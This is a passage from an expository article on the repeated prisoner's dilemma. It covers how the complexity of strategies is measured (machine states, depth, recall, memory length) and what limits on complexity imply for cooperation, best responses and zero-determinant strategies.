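Tit for Two Tats has no arrows between pairs, so the longest path is a single pair and the depth is 1 + 1 = 2, as expected. In the odd-even machine, the first pair has an arrow back to itself. Play can go round this cycle any number of times before the opponent defects, so the depth is infinite.

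Step 5 considers only paths that end in states with different responses because a machine may have more states than it needs. Someone could write Tit for Tat with two Mealy states that respond identically. An observer might never learn which state the machine was in, but would always know its next move.

A machine with S states has on the order of S² pairs of states. The algorithm searches from each pair and may visit all the others, so its running time grows as S⁴, or 65,536 for 16 states. Gaffney and colleagues also considered a more obvious method, which works backwards through every possible sequence of moves until the state is clear. In the worst case, this needs a tree whose size grows as 2 to the power S², or about 10⁷⁷ for 16 states.

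### Depths of the machines in the Axelrod library

When Gaffney and colleagues applied the algorithm to the 17 finite-state machines then in the Axelrod library, 13 had infinite depth:

| States | Machines | Finite depths | Machines with infinite depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | None | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 2 and 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | None | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | None | 1 |
| 16 | 5 | None | 5 |

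The number of states is a poor guide to depth in this sample. All four machines with two states have infinite depth, and all three machines with three states have finite depth. We can't use the sample to estimate what share of all machines have infinite depth, because it is small and far from random. Programmers tend to write a strategy as a machine when a short table isn't enough.

Changing a single entry can make a machine's depth infinite. In Tit for Two Tats, the player stays in state 1 after a cooperation. If the player instead goes to state 2, the states alternate during mutual cooperation, as they do in the odd-even machine, and the depth jumps from two to infinity. A training procedure that mutates machines at random can make this change in one step. Gaffney and colleagues suggest that future training could use their algorithm to keep only machines below a chosen depth.

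Even a finite depth can be much larger than the number of states. Engineers who design switching circuits studied this question decades earlier. Kohavi and Jha (2009), in *Memory, definiteness, and information losslessness of finite automata*, define the memory of a machine as the smallest number μ such that the last μ inputs and the corresponding outputs always determine its present state. For a machine with n states, μ is at most n(n − 1)/2 if it is finite. This limit is the number of pairs of different states. If a stretch of play that leaves two states possible returns to the same pair, it can repeat forever, and μ is not finite. Newborn (1968), in *Maximal Memory Binary Input-Binary Output Finite-Memory Sequential Machines*, showed that for every n some machine reaches the limit, even with only two possible inputs and two possible outputs. A player in the prisoner's dilemma has two of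 each, since the input is the opponent's move and the output is the player's reply. With 16 states, it can take 120 of the opponent's moves, along with the replies, to identify the state.

### When a player's own moves stop being reliable

All these calculations treat the player's own moves as evidence about the state. Grim has depth one only because the player's own last move reveals the state. The player's own moves also matter for the three-state strategy from the previous section that punishes forever after two defections in a row. Its depth is two in the Axelrod library's code, since a player who has just defected must already be punishing, and otherwise the opponent's last two moves are enough to determine the state.

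Execution errors break this link. Suppose a Grim player is punishing an opponent and plays C by mistake while the opponent also plays C, so the last round is CC. A player using the memory-one table (1, 0, 0, 0) goes back to cooperating. A player using a two-state machine that tracks whether anyone has ever defected stays in the punishing state and defects again. The table and the machine are the same strategy only when there are no errors. With errors, the table still has depth one, but the machine's depth is infinite, because a run of CC rounds of any length could be a series of mistakes by a player who is still punishing.

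The table and the machine produce different results when players make mistakes. Suppose the opponent tries to cooperate in every round, and each player's move goes wrong 1% of the time. With the table, mutual cooperation breaks down with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 per round and resumes with probability 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. In the long run, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation is 0.0099/(0.0099 + 0.0199), or about a third. The machine tries to defect in every round after the first defection, so in the long run mutual cooperation occurs only when the player slips, in about 1% of rounds.

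In *Recall and private monitoring*, Phelan and Skrzypacz (2015) define recall for games in which each player sees only a noisy private signal of what the other did. A machine has t-period recall if t is the smallest number such that any t rounds of experience determine its state, whatever the state was before. This must hold even for rounds in which the player departed from the strategy. Grim has infinite recall by this definition, since a round of CC leaves each of its two states unchanged. More generally, Phelan and Skrzypacz prove that recall is infinite exactly when some sequence of rounds returns each of two different states to itself.

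They also prove that a machine with D states has either infinite recall or a recall of at most D − 1 rounds. For 16 states the finite limit is 15 rounds, compared with 120 when the player's own moves are reliable evidence. Any 16-state machine that needs between 16 and 120 rounds under the older definition therefore has infinite recall under this one.

Allowing for errors can also increase the number of states. Murase and Baek ignored transitions caused by errors when they reduced their three-player strategies to between 10 and 14 states. When they included these transitions, the same strategies needed between 20 and 31. They preferred the smaller machines because they wanted to understand the strategies, but only the larger ones contain enough information to rebuild the original tables.

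### Remembering how the game began

Some strategies have infinite depth even if nobody makes mistakes. In one example from *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath 1991), the player defects forever if the opponent's first move is a defection. Otherwise, the player punishes later defections only until the opponent cooperates again, as in Tit for Tat. Suppose the opponent has defected for the last 1,000 rounds and now cooperates. The player has been defecting throughout in either case, so only the opponent's first move determines whether the player should now forgive.

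By the smallest-machine theorem, a Moore machine needs four states to play this strategy, one for each continuation: the original strategy, Tit for Tat opening with C, Tit for Tat opening with D, and Always Defect. Ben-Porath says that three states are enough, which is correct for a Mealy machine, but the paper uses Moore machines. A lookup table can store the strategy in four rows, one for each combination of the opponent's first and last moves, but the strategy still has infinite depth, as Gambler can.

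A strategy can use the opening and still have finite depth. For example, a player who repeats the opponent's first move forever has finite depth, because from round 3 onwards the player's own last move is a copy of that first move. Here too, an execution error could destroy the record.

Gaffney and colleagues prefer depth to the number of states as a measure of complexity because depth is a property of the strategy itself, while the number of states depends on how someone writes the strategy down. This is a fair objection to counting the states of whatever machine a training procedure produces. It is a weaker objection to counting the states of the smallest machine, since that number is also a property of the strategy once we have chosen between Moore and Mealy machines. Ben-Porath instead criticizes depth, because it makes some intuitively simple strategies infinitely complex. People who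 can process only a limited amount of information can still choose to remember one old fact. A machine can represent that choice, whereas a limit on recall rules it out by keeping only recent information.

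## How many states does cooperation need?

Two Grim players cooperate in every round, and each needs only two Moore states. One state would be too few, because a one-state Moore machine always makes the same move, and a player who always cooperates would keep cooperating even against Always Defect. Two states are therefore enough, but the number changes if players prefer smaller machines or know when the game will end.

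### Dropping unused states

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) has each player choose a Moore machine to play an infinitely repeated game. A player wants the highest possible average payoff and, among the machines that earn it, prefers the one with the fewest states. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, meaning that no saving in states can make up for even the smallest loss in payoff.

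Players in this model have only a very slight preference for fewer states, but it is enough to make a pair of Grim players unstable. Both cooperate in every round, so neither ever enters the punishing state. Either player can delete that state and still earn 3 a round, with one state instead of two. The other can then switch to Always Defect and earn 5 a round. Two Tit for Tat players who start by cooperating have the same problem, because neither ever uses the state that plays D.

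Rubinstein's solution requires more than a Nash equilibrium. Each machine must remain the best choice from every round onwards, so players also drop any state that is useful only at the start. Players can still make threats, but only ones they can carry out with states that also come up in ordinary play. Rubinstein compares this to social institutions and human abilities, which tend to decay without regular use.

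### What the cycle can look like

Two finite machines must eventually return to an earlier pair of states, and from then on play repeats in a cycle. Rubinstein proves that neither player enters the same state twice within one cycle, so each player keeps track of the exact position in it. He also proves that whenever one player switches between C and D, the other switches at the same time.

To see why players must change moves together, suppose they repeat the outcomes CC, CD and DC, which earns each of them 8/3, or about 2.67, on average. The first player's moves are C, C, D, and a machine that counts through them uses three states. But the second player's moves are C, D, C, so the first player can produce the same play with two states by cooperating until the second defects, then defecting once and starting again. The second player can also save a state, by cooperating until the first cooperates,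 then defecting once and starting again. Whenever only one player changes moves, the other can use that change as a signal instead of using an extra state to count.

A cycle can therefore mix CC with DD, or CD with DC, but it can't combine outcomes from both pairs. This still allows CC, so Rubinstein needs a further argument to exclude it.

If every round of the cycle is CC, each player needs only one state and has no defence against Always Defect. If the cycle mixes CC and DD, a player who defects in a CC round earns 5 instead of 3. The opponent's machine can respond only by moving to some point in the cycle, because it has no other states. The defector can carry on from that point, so the only punishment is missing the rounds in between. To deter the defection, those rounds must have a higher average payoff than the cycle as a whole.

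Any DD rounds at the end of the missed stretch only lower its average payoff, so we can drop them and end the stretch at its last CC round. Applying the same argument to a defection in that round gives another stretch whose average payoff is higher than the cycle's, and which starts where the previous one ended. Because the cycle is finite, repeating the argument eventually leads back to an earlier starting point. The stretches between leaving that point and returning to it make up one or more complete cycles, yet each has a higher average payoff than the cycle. This is impossible, so at least one defection must be profitable.

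For example, players who repeat CC, CC, DD average 7/3 per round. If a defection in the first round of the cycle sends the opponent straight to DD, a player who defects in that round every time alternates between earning 5 and 1, which averages 3.

Only two kinds of outcome survive: defection in every round, or a cycle of CD and DC in which both players average more than 1. Equal turns earn each player 2.5. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls the simplest arrangement "Give and Take". Both players use the machine below, but one starts in Take and the other in Give:

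| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | D | Give | Take |
| Give | C | Take | Take |

If a player refuses to give, the opponent stays in Take and keeps defecting until the player cooperates. Each player uses Take both to punish and to collect, so neither can drop it without losing payoff.

### Showing the punishment first

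Full cooperation returns if the players choose their machines before the game and never reconsider. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) studies ordinary Nash equilibria, in which a state can be worth keeping even if the player uses it only once.

Rubinstein's later chapter gives an example with a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5. Each player starts in a Showoff state, which plays D, and moves to a cooperative state only if the opponent also defects. If the opponent defects while the player is in the cooperative state, the player returns to Showoff. Two such players defect in round 1 and cooperate ever after, so they average 3. Neither can drop the Showoff state, because a player who never defects leaves the other stuck in it. Against this strategy, Always Defect alternates between payoffs of 1 and 4, for an average of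 2.5.

With a temptation payoff of 5, this example fails because Always Defect does as well as cooperating with one state instead of two. It earns 5 and 1 in turn, which averages exactly 3. A longer opening solves the problem if both players defect for two rounds before they cooperate, and start over after any departure from this plan. Always Defect then averages (5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 7/3. No two-state machine can earn 3, because getting through the opening takes two states and cooperating takes a third. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, full cooperation therefore needs three states for each player, since a two-state machine that ends up cooperating can punish for only one round at a time.

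Players' preference for strategies with fewer states still rules out most of the equilibrium payoffs that ordinary theory allows. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, says that patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in which both get more than they can guarantee themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting. Rubinstein and Abreu show that only payoff pairs on two lines remain. One line runs from (1, 1) to (3, 3) and consists of averages of the DD and CC payoffs. The other consists of averages of the CD and DC payoffs that give both players at least 1.

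For example, the cycle CC, CD pays the two players 1.5 and 4. The folk theorem allows it, but here the first player can merge two cooperative states into one, losing the ability to punish. The players can still average 8/3 each, as in the earlier example, by playing five rounds of CC and one of DD, but not by playing the cycle CC, CD, DC.

The two machines in equilibrium always have the same number of states. An opponent with m states can put a player in only m different situations, and the player can earn the highest possible average payoff by using one fixed move in each. The best response therefore never needs more than m states.

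### Putting a price on each state

*Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) traces the loss of equilibria to the assumptions that players would add any number of states for the smallest gain and that they don't choose their machines at random. The paper instead subtracts an amount c for each state from a player's average payoff and lets players draw their machines at random before the game. As c shrinks towards zero, so does the total deduction for the machines, and every feasible pair of payoffs in which both players get more than 1 is a limit of equilibrium payoffs, as in the folk theorem. If players can't randomize, the old result still holds despite the deduction.

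Their main example uses a temptation payoff of 4 and a cycle of one DD, two CC and three CD, which pays the players 7/6 and 19/6. Rubinstein and Abreu's result excludes these payoffs. For a large number k, play has three phases:

1. Both players defect for k³ rounds, which shows that they can punish.
2. They alternate between k rounds of CC and k rounds of DD, for 2k + 1 blocks in all, with one extra round of CC at the end.
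3. They repeat the six-round cycle forever.

In the third phase, the machines mostly reuse states from the second. Some of these states have to accept either move by the opponent, so the opponent could exploit them. Each player therefore draws at random which states to reuse. An opponent then has to search for the exploitable states, and each wrong guess sets off another k³ rounds of defection. A machine needs about k³ additional states to get through each of these punishments. If the deduction from the payoff for each state is the right size, the total deduction for these additional states is more than the search can gain. If the deduction were close to zero, a player would build the huge machine and the arrangement would collapse.

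The price c must also be low enough that players don't gain by dropping the punishment. Hernández and Solan's upper and lower limits on c are compatible only if k is greater than 288, which means about 25 million states for each player. If states cost nothing, seven are enough: six to follow the cycle and one to punish any departure from it. Smaller machines than those in the proof may work at a positive price, but the proof gives little reason to expect real players to reach such an outcome.

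### When the players know the last round

In a game of known length, backward induction leads players with unlimited memory to defect in every round, but limiting the number of states can make cooperation possible. From now on, T stands for the number of rounds, not the temptation payoff.

Suppose a game lasts four rounds, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and no machine may have more than three states. Two Grim players earn 12 points each. The only way to earn more against Grim is to play C, C, C, D, which earns 14. The opponent cooperates throughout, so the player can't tell the round number from the opponent's moves and needs a separate state for each of the four rounds. With three states, a player who defects at all must do so by round 3. The best such plan is C, C, D, D, which earns 3 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 12. This is no more than cooperation earns, so two Grim players are in equilibrium.

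The same reasoning works for any T if machines have at least two but fewer than T states. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* make this claim for Tit for Tat, but whether it holds for that strategy depends on the payoffs. In the four-round game, a two-state machine that plays C, D, C, D against Tit for Tat earns 3 + 5 + 0 + 5 = 13, more than the 12 it would earn by always cooperating. If the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, the machine earns only 11 and the claim holds.

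Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved a much stronger result, which covers machines with far more states than the game has rounds. For every positive whole number k, there is a length T₀ such that in any game of T ≥ T₀ rounds, if the limits on both machines lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives each player an average within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. For example, if 10,000 rounds are enough for the theorem to apply with k = 2, the limits could be anywhere from 100 to 100 million states and some equilibrium would give each player an average of at least 2.5.

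A machine with 100 million states could easily count to 10,000 if it had nothing else to do. The players prevent this by opening with random sequences of C and D that they must remember, which Rubinstein calls "a password to heaven". Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994) use a similar method. According to the University of Illinois slides on their proof, the players exchange "business cards" made of moves and then even out any difference in score. After that, they alternate between stretches of cooperation and rounds in which they prove that they still remember both cards. Any mistake leads to defection for the rest of the game.

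A simplified example shows why this stops a machine from counting. Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the opponent opens with a code of nine moves, so there are 512 possible codes. Play then runs in loops of 100 rounds, and the player must repeat the code at the end of each loop. A machine needs about 512 × 100 = 51,200 states to track the code and the position in the loop. Suppose it is allowed no more states than that.

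To count to the last round after one code, the machine would need about 10,000 states for that code instead of 100. It would have to take the extra 9,900 states from 99 other codes, which it could then no longer repeat. The player would gain a few points with probability 1/512, but would lose the benefits of cooperation for almost the entire game with probability 99/512. So counting isn't worth it, even though the machine has five times as many states as the game has rounds.

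### How large the machines can be

Later theorems require much weaker conditions. According to Neyman's survey, cooperation remains possible if the smaller machine's limit keeps growing with T, but more slowly than any exponential function of T. The larger machine can be any size. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved a special case for the payoffs from repeating a single outcome, such as mutual cooperation. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Neyman, 1998) adds that the equilibrium payoffs converge to the whole set in the folk theorem if both limits are at least T and one of them grows more slowly than exponentially.

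Players defect again once both limits are exponentially large in the number of rounds. In a game of T rounds, any strategy needs at most 2ᵀ − 1 states, one for each sequence of moves the opponent may have made so far, including the empty sequence before round 1. That is 1,023 states for ten rounds and about 10³⁰ for 100. Limits this high don't restrict the players, so backward induction applies again.

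These theorems show that cooperation is compatible with strict payoff maximization, but the equilibria behind them are fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that cooperation achieved by "exhausting" the machine would collapse under noise. In the example above, the two players make 200 moves in each loop. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, they have a 13% chance of completing the first loop without an error, and a single error can end cooperation for good.

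In *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, a set of slides on Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's paper, Yue and Mengrui call the result fragile because a larger machine can earn more. This is true of any equilibrium whose codes use all of the machines' states. But Neyman's later bounds show that players can design a different equilibrium for the new limits, as long as one machine remains small enough. A more serious weakness is that the theorem hardly explains why people also cooperate in short games of known length. Someone who can count to ten can keep track of a ten-round game without exhausting their memory.

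### Remembering only a few rounds

If players are limited in how many rounds they can recall, rather than in how many states they can use, and the game has no known end, recalling one round is enough for full cooperation. Two players who both use Grim's table are in a subgame perfect equilibrium if they are patient enough, meaning their strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those the strategies would never produce.

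One round of memory supports few other payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. If both players respond only to the last outcome and neither randomizes, each outcome is always followed by the same next outcome, so none can occur twice in a cycle. A cycle therefore consists of one or more of the four outcomes, each occurring once. Of the 15 possible sets of outcomes, 11 give both players an average of at least 1, and two of those give the same pair of averages. That leaves at most ten pairs of average payoffs, whereas the folk theorem allows infinitely many.

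Whether one round of memory is enough depends on how many actions players can choose from. *Repeated Games with One-Memory* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2009) proves a folk theorem for players who remember one round but choose from a continuous range of actions, such as any contribution between 0 and 100. A player can then record earlier events by changing a contribution very slightly, with almost no effect on anyone's payoff. A player who can choose only C or D can't make such small changes. The paper also gives examples of games in which one round of memory can't support every payoff that full memory can.

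With few actions, players need longer recall. Hernández and Solan's example uses a six-round cycle (DD, CC, CC, CD, CD, CD). Remembering two rounds is not enough to follow it, because two CDs in a row can come before either another CD or DD. Three rounds are enough to follow the cycle, but not to enforce it by continuing when the remembered outcomes fit and defecting otherwise. If the first player defects in the last of the three CD rounds, the outcome is DD, and the last three outcomes (CD, CD, DD) are the same as after a normal cycle. With five rounds, the players can enforce the cycle this way, because a player who deviates can never restore a history that looks normal.

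Mailath and Olszewski prove that patient players with bounded recall can sustain the payoffs in the folk theorem. No single length of recall works for all payoffs, and their general result assumes that players know the round number. *Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2016) later removed that assumption.

Both folk theorems assume that players observe each other's moves perfectly. Mailath and Olszewski show that their equilibria remain equilibria when players observe moves privately and slightly inaccurately, as long as the players' observations nearly always agree. Bounded recall helps because a disagreement about a distant round can't directly affect anyone's next move.

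In *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall*, Neyman and Okada (2009) let recall grow as the game goes on. A player who remembers a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the current round number can secure the same minimum payoff as a player with full recall. Such a player remembers only twice as many rounds in round 1,000,000 as in round 1,000. Neyman and Okada use this to prove a version of the folk theorem. The result matters most in games where players must be unpredictable to protect themselves or punish others, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, where Always Defect protects a player and punishes the opponent without any memory.

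### How much depends on the measure

The table below compares what different measures and limits imply for full cooperation in the infinitely repeated game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no execution errors:

| What the players face | Can they average 3 each in equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| A limit of two or more Moore states, at no cost | Yes, with Grim |
| A limit of one or more remembered rounds, at no cost | Yes, with Grim |
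| Payoff first, then Moore states, with a choice before the game | Yes, with three states each |
| Payoff first, then Moore states, with a new choice in every round | No |
| Payoff first, then Mealy states | Yes, with Tit for Tat |
| Payoff first, then Moore states, then transitions | No |

Tit for Tat needs only one Mealy state, the same number as a player who always cooperates, so giving up the ability to punish doesn't reduce the number of states. No strategy can average more than 3 against Tit for Tat either, so two Tit for Tat players are in equilibrium, even if they can reconsider their machines in every round. Rubinstein's argument against full cooperation thus depends on counting a response to the opponent's last move as an extra state. Rubinstein calls this measure of complexity naive and suggests that other measures might take account of the transitions between states.

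Counting transitions as well as states makes cooperation harder. Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated Games, Finite Automata, and Complexity*, consider players who minimize states first and then transitions. A machine needs at least two transitions out of some state to respond to the opponent's moves, but only one out of each state to run through its cycle. If the opponent never deviates, the extra transitions have no use, so players drop them, just as they drop Grim's punishing state. Neither player can then respond to a defection, so both defect in every round.

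A limit on machine size generally harms cooperation less than a preference for simplicity does, because players who stay within the limit have no reason to give up an unused threat. Neyman's survey includes Ben-Porath's result that, in the infinitely repeated game, the equilibrium payoffs approach the full set of payoffs in the folk theorem as the limits on both machines grow, as long as neither machine is exponentially larger than the other.

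Whether keeping an unused threat is a real burden depends on the player. A company that trains staff for a response it never uses may well cut the training. But a person who can remember the opponent's last move gains little by resolving to ignore it, so the Mealy count is more natural for a strategy as simple as Tit for Tat. None of these measures includes the effort of choosing a machine. In Hernández and Solan's model, each of a player's 25 million states reduces the player's payoff, but working out which machines to choose, and with what probabilities, does not.

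## Does it pay to remember more than the opponent?

Against an opponent who sticks to a memory-n strategy in a game without end, a player with a longer memory can't earn more than the best memory-n strategy does. For example, a player facing a memory-one opponent gains nothing by remembering the round before last. Press and Dyson contrast this with bridge, where a player who remembers every card has an advantage over one who remembers only the last trick.

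### Replacing a long memory with averages

The proof replaces a long-memory strategy with a shorter-memory one that leaves both players' payoffs unchanged. If the opponent remembers one round, the proof calculates how often the player cooperates immediately after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. These four frequencies define a memory-one strategy.

For example, suppose the player uses Tit for Two Tats, and the opponent cooperates with probability 1/2 after the player cooperates and 1/4 after the player defects. An average stretch of 17 rounds then contains these outcomes, with the player's move first:

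| Last round | Rounds in 17 | Tit for Two Tats next | Average probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 5 | Cooperates | 1 |
| CD | 6 | Cooperates after 4, defects after 2 | 2/3 |
| DC | 2 | Cooperates | 1 |
| DD | 4 | Defects | 0 |

After CD, where the player cooperated and the opponent defected, Tit for Two Tats cooperates if the opponent has defected only once and defects if the opponent has defected twice in a row. A memory-one player can't tell these cases apart, so the substitute strategy (1, 2/3, 1, 0) cooperates after CD with probability 2/3. With either strategy, the player averages 29/17 (about 1.71) and the opponent 49/17 (about 2.88).

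In general, let s be the last round, h everything before it, and q(s, h) the player's probability of cooperating. The substitute strategy is

q̄(s) = sum over h of P(h | s) × q(s, h)

The opponent looks only at s, so given s, the opponent's next move is independent of h. The chance that both players cooperate next is then the opponent's probability of cooperating multiplied by q̄(s), and the other three outcomes work the same way. The frequencies that the long-memory strategy produces are therefore also a stationary distribution for the short one, and payoffs depend only on these frequencies.

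The substitute works against one particular opponent. If the opponent cooperated after a cooperation 90% of the time instead of 50%, the player would have to cooperate after CD with probability 10/11 instead of 2/3. Press and Dyson point out that the player would need to play or simulate the longer strategy to find these averages.

Press passes on a simpler explanation from the economist Drew Fudenberg in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. Nothing physical links one round to the next, so a player's only reason to respond to the past is that the opponent responds to it.

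### Finding the best response

We can also treat a fixed opponent as part of the environment. Against a memory-n opponent, the player is in one of 4ⁿ situations, one for each record of the last n rounds. The situation and the player's next move determine the expected payoff and the chances of each new situation. This is a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning by a single decision-maker. It always has a best plan that picks one definite move in each situation.

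Take an opponent who overlooks nine defections in ten but, after retaliating, keeps defecting until the player cooperates. From the opponent's side, the four probabilities are (1, 0.9, 1, 0). The player wants a long-run average g and a value V for each situation that satisfy

g + V(s) = the larger, over C and D, of (expected payoff now + expected V of the next situation)

The solution is g = 4.25, with V equal to 0 after CC and CD, −0.75 after DC and −4.25 after DD. The last two columns below show the expected payoff minus 4.25, plus the expected value of the next situation:

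| Last round | Chance the opponent cooperates | If the player cooperates | If the player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | −1.25 | 0 |
| CD | 1 | −1.25 | 0 |
| DC | 0.9 | −1.55 | −0.75 |
| DD | 0 | −4.25 | −7.50 |

The best plan is to defect except after DD. On average, the player exploits the opponent ten times, earning 5 points each time, before the opponent retaliates. The player earns 1 point in the retaliation round and 0 in the next, when it cooperates to placate the opponent. The total is 51 points over 12 rounds, or 4.25 per round. Always cooperating averages 3 points per round, and always defecting averages 1 because it ends in permanent retaliation.

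The same table shows why more memory can't help. In every situation, the expected payoff minus 4.25, plus the change in V, is at most 0 for either move. This holds however the player chooses the move, even with a perfect record of the game. Summed over many rounds, the changes in V cancel except for the first and last values, so no strategy can average more than 4.25 in the long run. If the last round is known, a player could gain slightly by planning for the end, but would beat the plan in the table by at most 4.25 points in total, however long the game lasts.

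This makes equilibria much easier to check. A memory-one strategy is in equilibrium with itself if none of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies does better against it than it does against itself. This holds even if players can use strategies of any complexity. For a memory-two strategy, there are 65,536 deterministic strategies to check.

Longer memory can still make new equilibria possible. In *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, Zhu and Lin (2025) describe one player who remembers two rounds and another who remembers three. If the first commits to a two-round strategy, the second needs to remember only two rounds to respond as well as possible. But the first may need to remember three rounds to respond as well as possible to a three-round strategy. Players who remember only two rounds also can't follow the six-round cycle of cooperation in the previous section.

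### Which summary of the past is enough

Memory-n strategies are only one way to limit what a player knows. *Should I remember more than you?* (Levínský, Neyman and Zelený, 2020) considers opponents who act on some summary of the history, called a factor. Its theorem requires the summary to be recursive, meaning that each new summary can be worked out from the old one and the latest round. If the opponent uses a recursive summary, the player has a deterministic best response that uses the same summary and remains a best response after every possible history.

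A record of the last n rounds is a recursive summary, because the player can update it by adding the newest round and dropping the oldest. A count of how often someone cooperated in the last two rounds isn't recursive, because updating it requires knowing which move to drop, as with the counting strategies in the first section. The current state of an opponent's finite-state machine is recursive, which is another way to see why a best response to a machine with m states never needs more than m states.

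*Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026) extends the averaging argument to such summaries. If the opponent's summary is recursive and covers a limited number of rounds, the player can replace any strategy with one based on the same summary without changing either player's payoff. The proof covers games with a fixed chance of continuing after each round, which Press and Dyson's argument did not.

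In one example, the opponent cooperates with probability 1 if both players cooperated in the last round, 1/4 if only one did, whichever one it was, and 0 if neither did. The player cooperates with probability 1 after exploiting the opponent and 1/4 after being exploited. In the long run, the opponent exploits the player three times as often as the player exploits the opponent. The player can therefore cooperate with probability 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16 in both cases without changing either player's payoff.

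The player may need a different kind of memory from the opponent's, even if not a longer one. An opponent with a reactive-n strategy responds to the player's last n moves, so the player has to remember those moves. LaPorte and colleagues illustrate this in a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Their reactive-2 strategy cooperates with probability 1 if the opponent cooperated in both of the last two rounds, 0.85 if in one and 0 if in neither. It earns 2.00 against itself, and no other reactive-2 strategy earns more against it. But a player who alternates between C and D has always cooperated in one of the last two rounds, so it receives an average benefit of 2.55 per round at an average cost of 0.5, for a payoff of 2.05. To alternate, a player must remember its own last move, which reactive strategies don't do. A simulation limited to reactive-2 strategies could therefore make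 this one look stable when an equally simple strategy would earn more against it.

All 15 ways to group the four outcomes of one round give recursive summaries, but only 78,721 of the roughly ten billion ways to group two-round histories do. Adding enough detail makes any summary recursive.

Zhu and Lin prove the matching result for stochastic games, in which the players' moves can also change the game they play next. If every opponent bases its moves on the current game and the last K rounds, the player needs to remember no more than that. If the opponents' memories differ in length, the longest one determines how much the player needs.

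### When less memory is enough

In the donation game, a player can sometimes remember less than the opponent without getting a lower payoff. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), in *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, prove that against a reactive-n opponent, some best response uses only the player's own last n − 1 moves. The theorem holds for all additive games, in which a player's payoff is the sum of a term that depends on the player's own move and a term that depends on the opponent's.

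The proof cuts a cycle of moves in two. Suppose the opponent remembers three moves and the player repeats CCCD. The player must also remember three moves, because the move after CC is C if a D came before it and D if a C did. Swapping these two next moves gives two separate cycles, C and CCD. Together they contain the same four three-move histories as the original cycle, with the same moves by the player and the same responses from the opponent. In an additive game, the average payoff of CCCD is therefore 1/4 of the payoff of C plus 3/4 of the payoff of CCD. So at least one of the simpler cycles does as well as the original, and a player can follow either with two moves of memory.

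For a reactive-1 opponent, this means that always cooperating or always defecting is a best response. This can fail with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are not additive. Suppose the opponent plays Generous Tit for Tat and forgives half of all defections. Always cooperating and always defecting both average 3. A player who alternates earns 5 when defecting after a cooperation and an expected 1.5 when cooperating after a defection, which averages 3.25. To alternate, the player has to remember one move. The theorem also does not hold in general if the opponent responds to its own past moves as well as the player's.

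When the theorem applies, it reduces the work of checking an equilibrium. For a reactive-3 strategy in the donation game, researchers need to compare its payoff with those of 16 alternatives instead of 256.

*Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) uses this to find every reactive-1 strategy that is in equilibrium with itself, for any finite number of actions. It sorts the equilibria by the set of actions that two players with the same strategy end up using. An opponent must earn the same payoff whichever action in the set they play constantly, and must not earn more by constantly playing an action outside it.

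In the donation game, let x be the probability of cooperating after a cooperation and y the probability after a defection. Against this strategy, always cooperating earns bx − c and always defecting earns by. Three kinds of equilibrium follow:

| Moves in the long run | Condition | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only C | x = 1 and y ≤ 1 − c/b | y is at most 2/3 |
| Only D | y = 0 and x ≤ c/b | x is at most 1/3 |
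| Both | x − y = c/b | x exceeds y by exactly 1/3 |

If the opening move affects which actions the players end up using, as with Tit for Tat, it must lead to the right ones. With three actions there are seven kinds of equilibrium, one for each non-empty set of actions. All seven hold against opponents with any finite memory, because an opponent's average payoff depends only on how often they use each action.

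### Forcing a payoff on the opponent

A player with one round of memory can also control the opponent's payoff, however much the opponent remembers. Consider the strategy (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The table counts the player's last move as 1 for C and 0 for D:

| Last round | Opponent's payoff | Player's last move | Next probability of cooperating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
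| CD | 5 | 1 | 1/4 | −3/4 |
| DC | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | +1/2 |
| DD | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 |

Each change equals a quarter of (2 − the opponent's payoff). Over a long game, the changes must average zero, because the share of rounds in which the player cooperates can't rise or fall forever. The opponent's payoff must therefore average 2, whether the opponent always cooperates, always defects, or follows a rule based on the last million rounds.

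Press and Dyson found a whole family of such strategies, which they call zero-determinant strategies after the algebra they used to derive them. A player can fix the opponent's average at any value from 1 to 3, but can't fix their own. A player can also force a relation between the two payoffs. For the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) from the first section, the changes are −4/26, −13/26, 7/26 and 0. Each equals 1/26 of

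(player's payoff − 1) − 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1)

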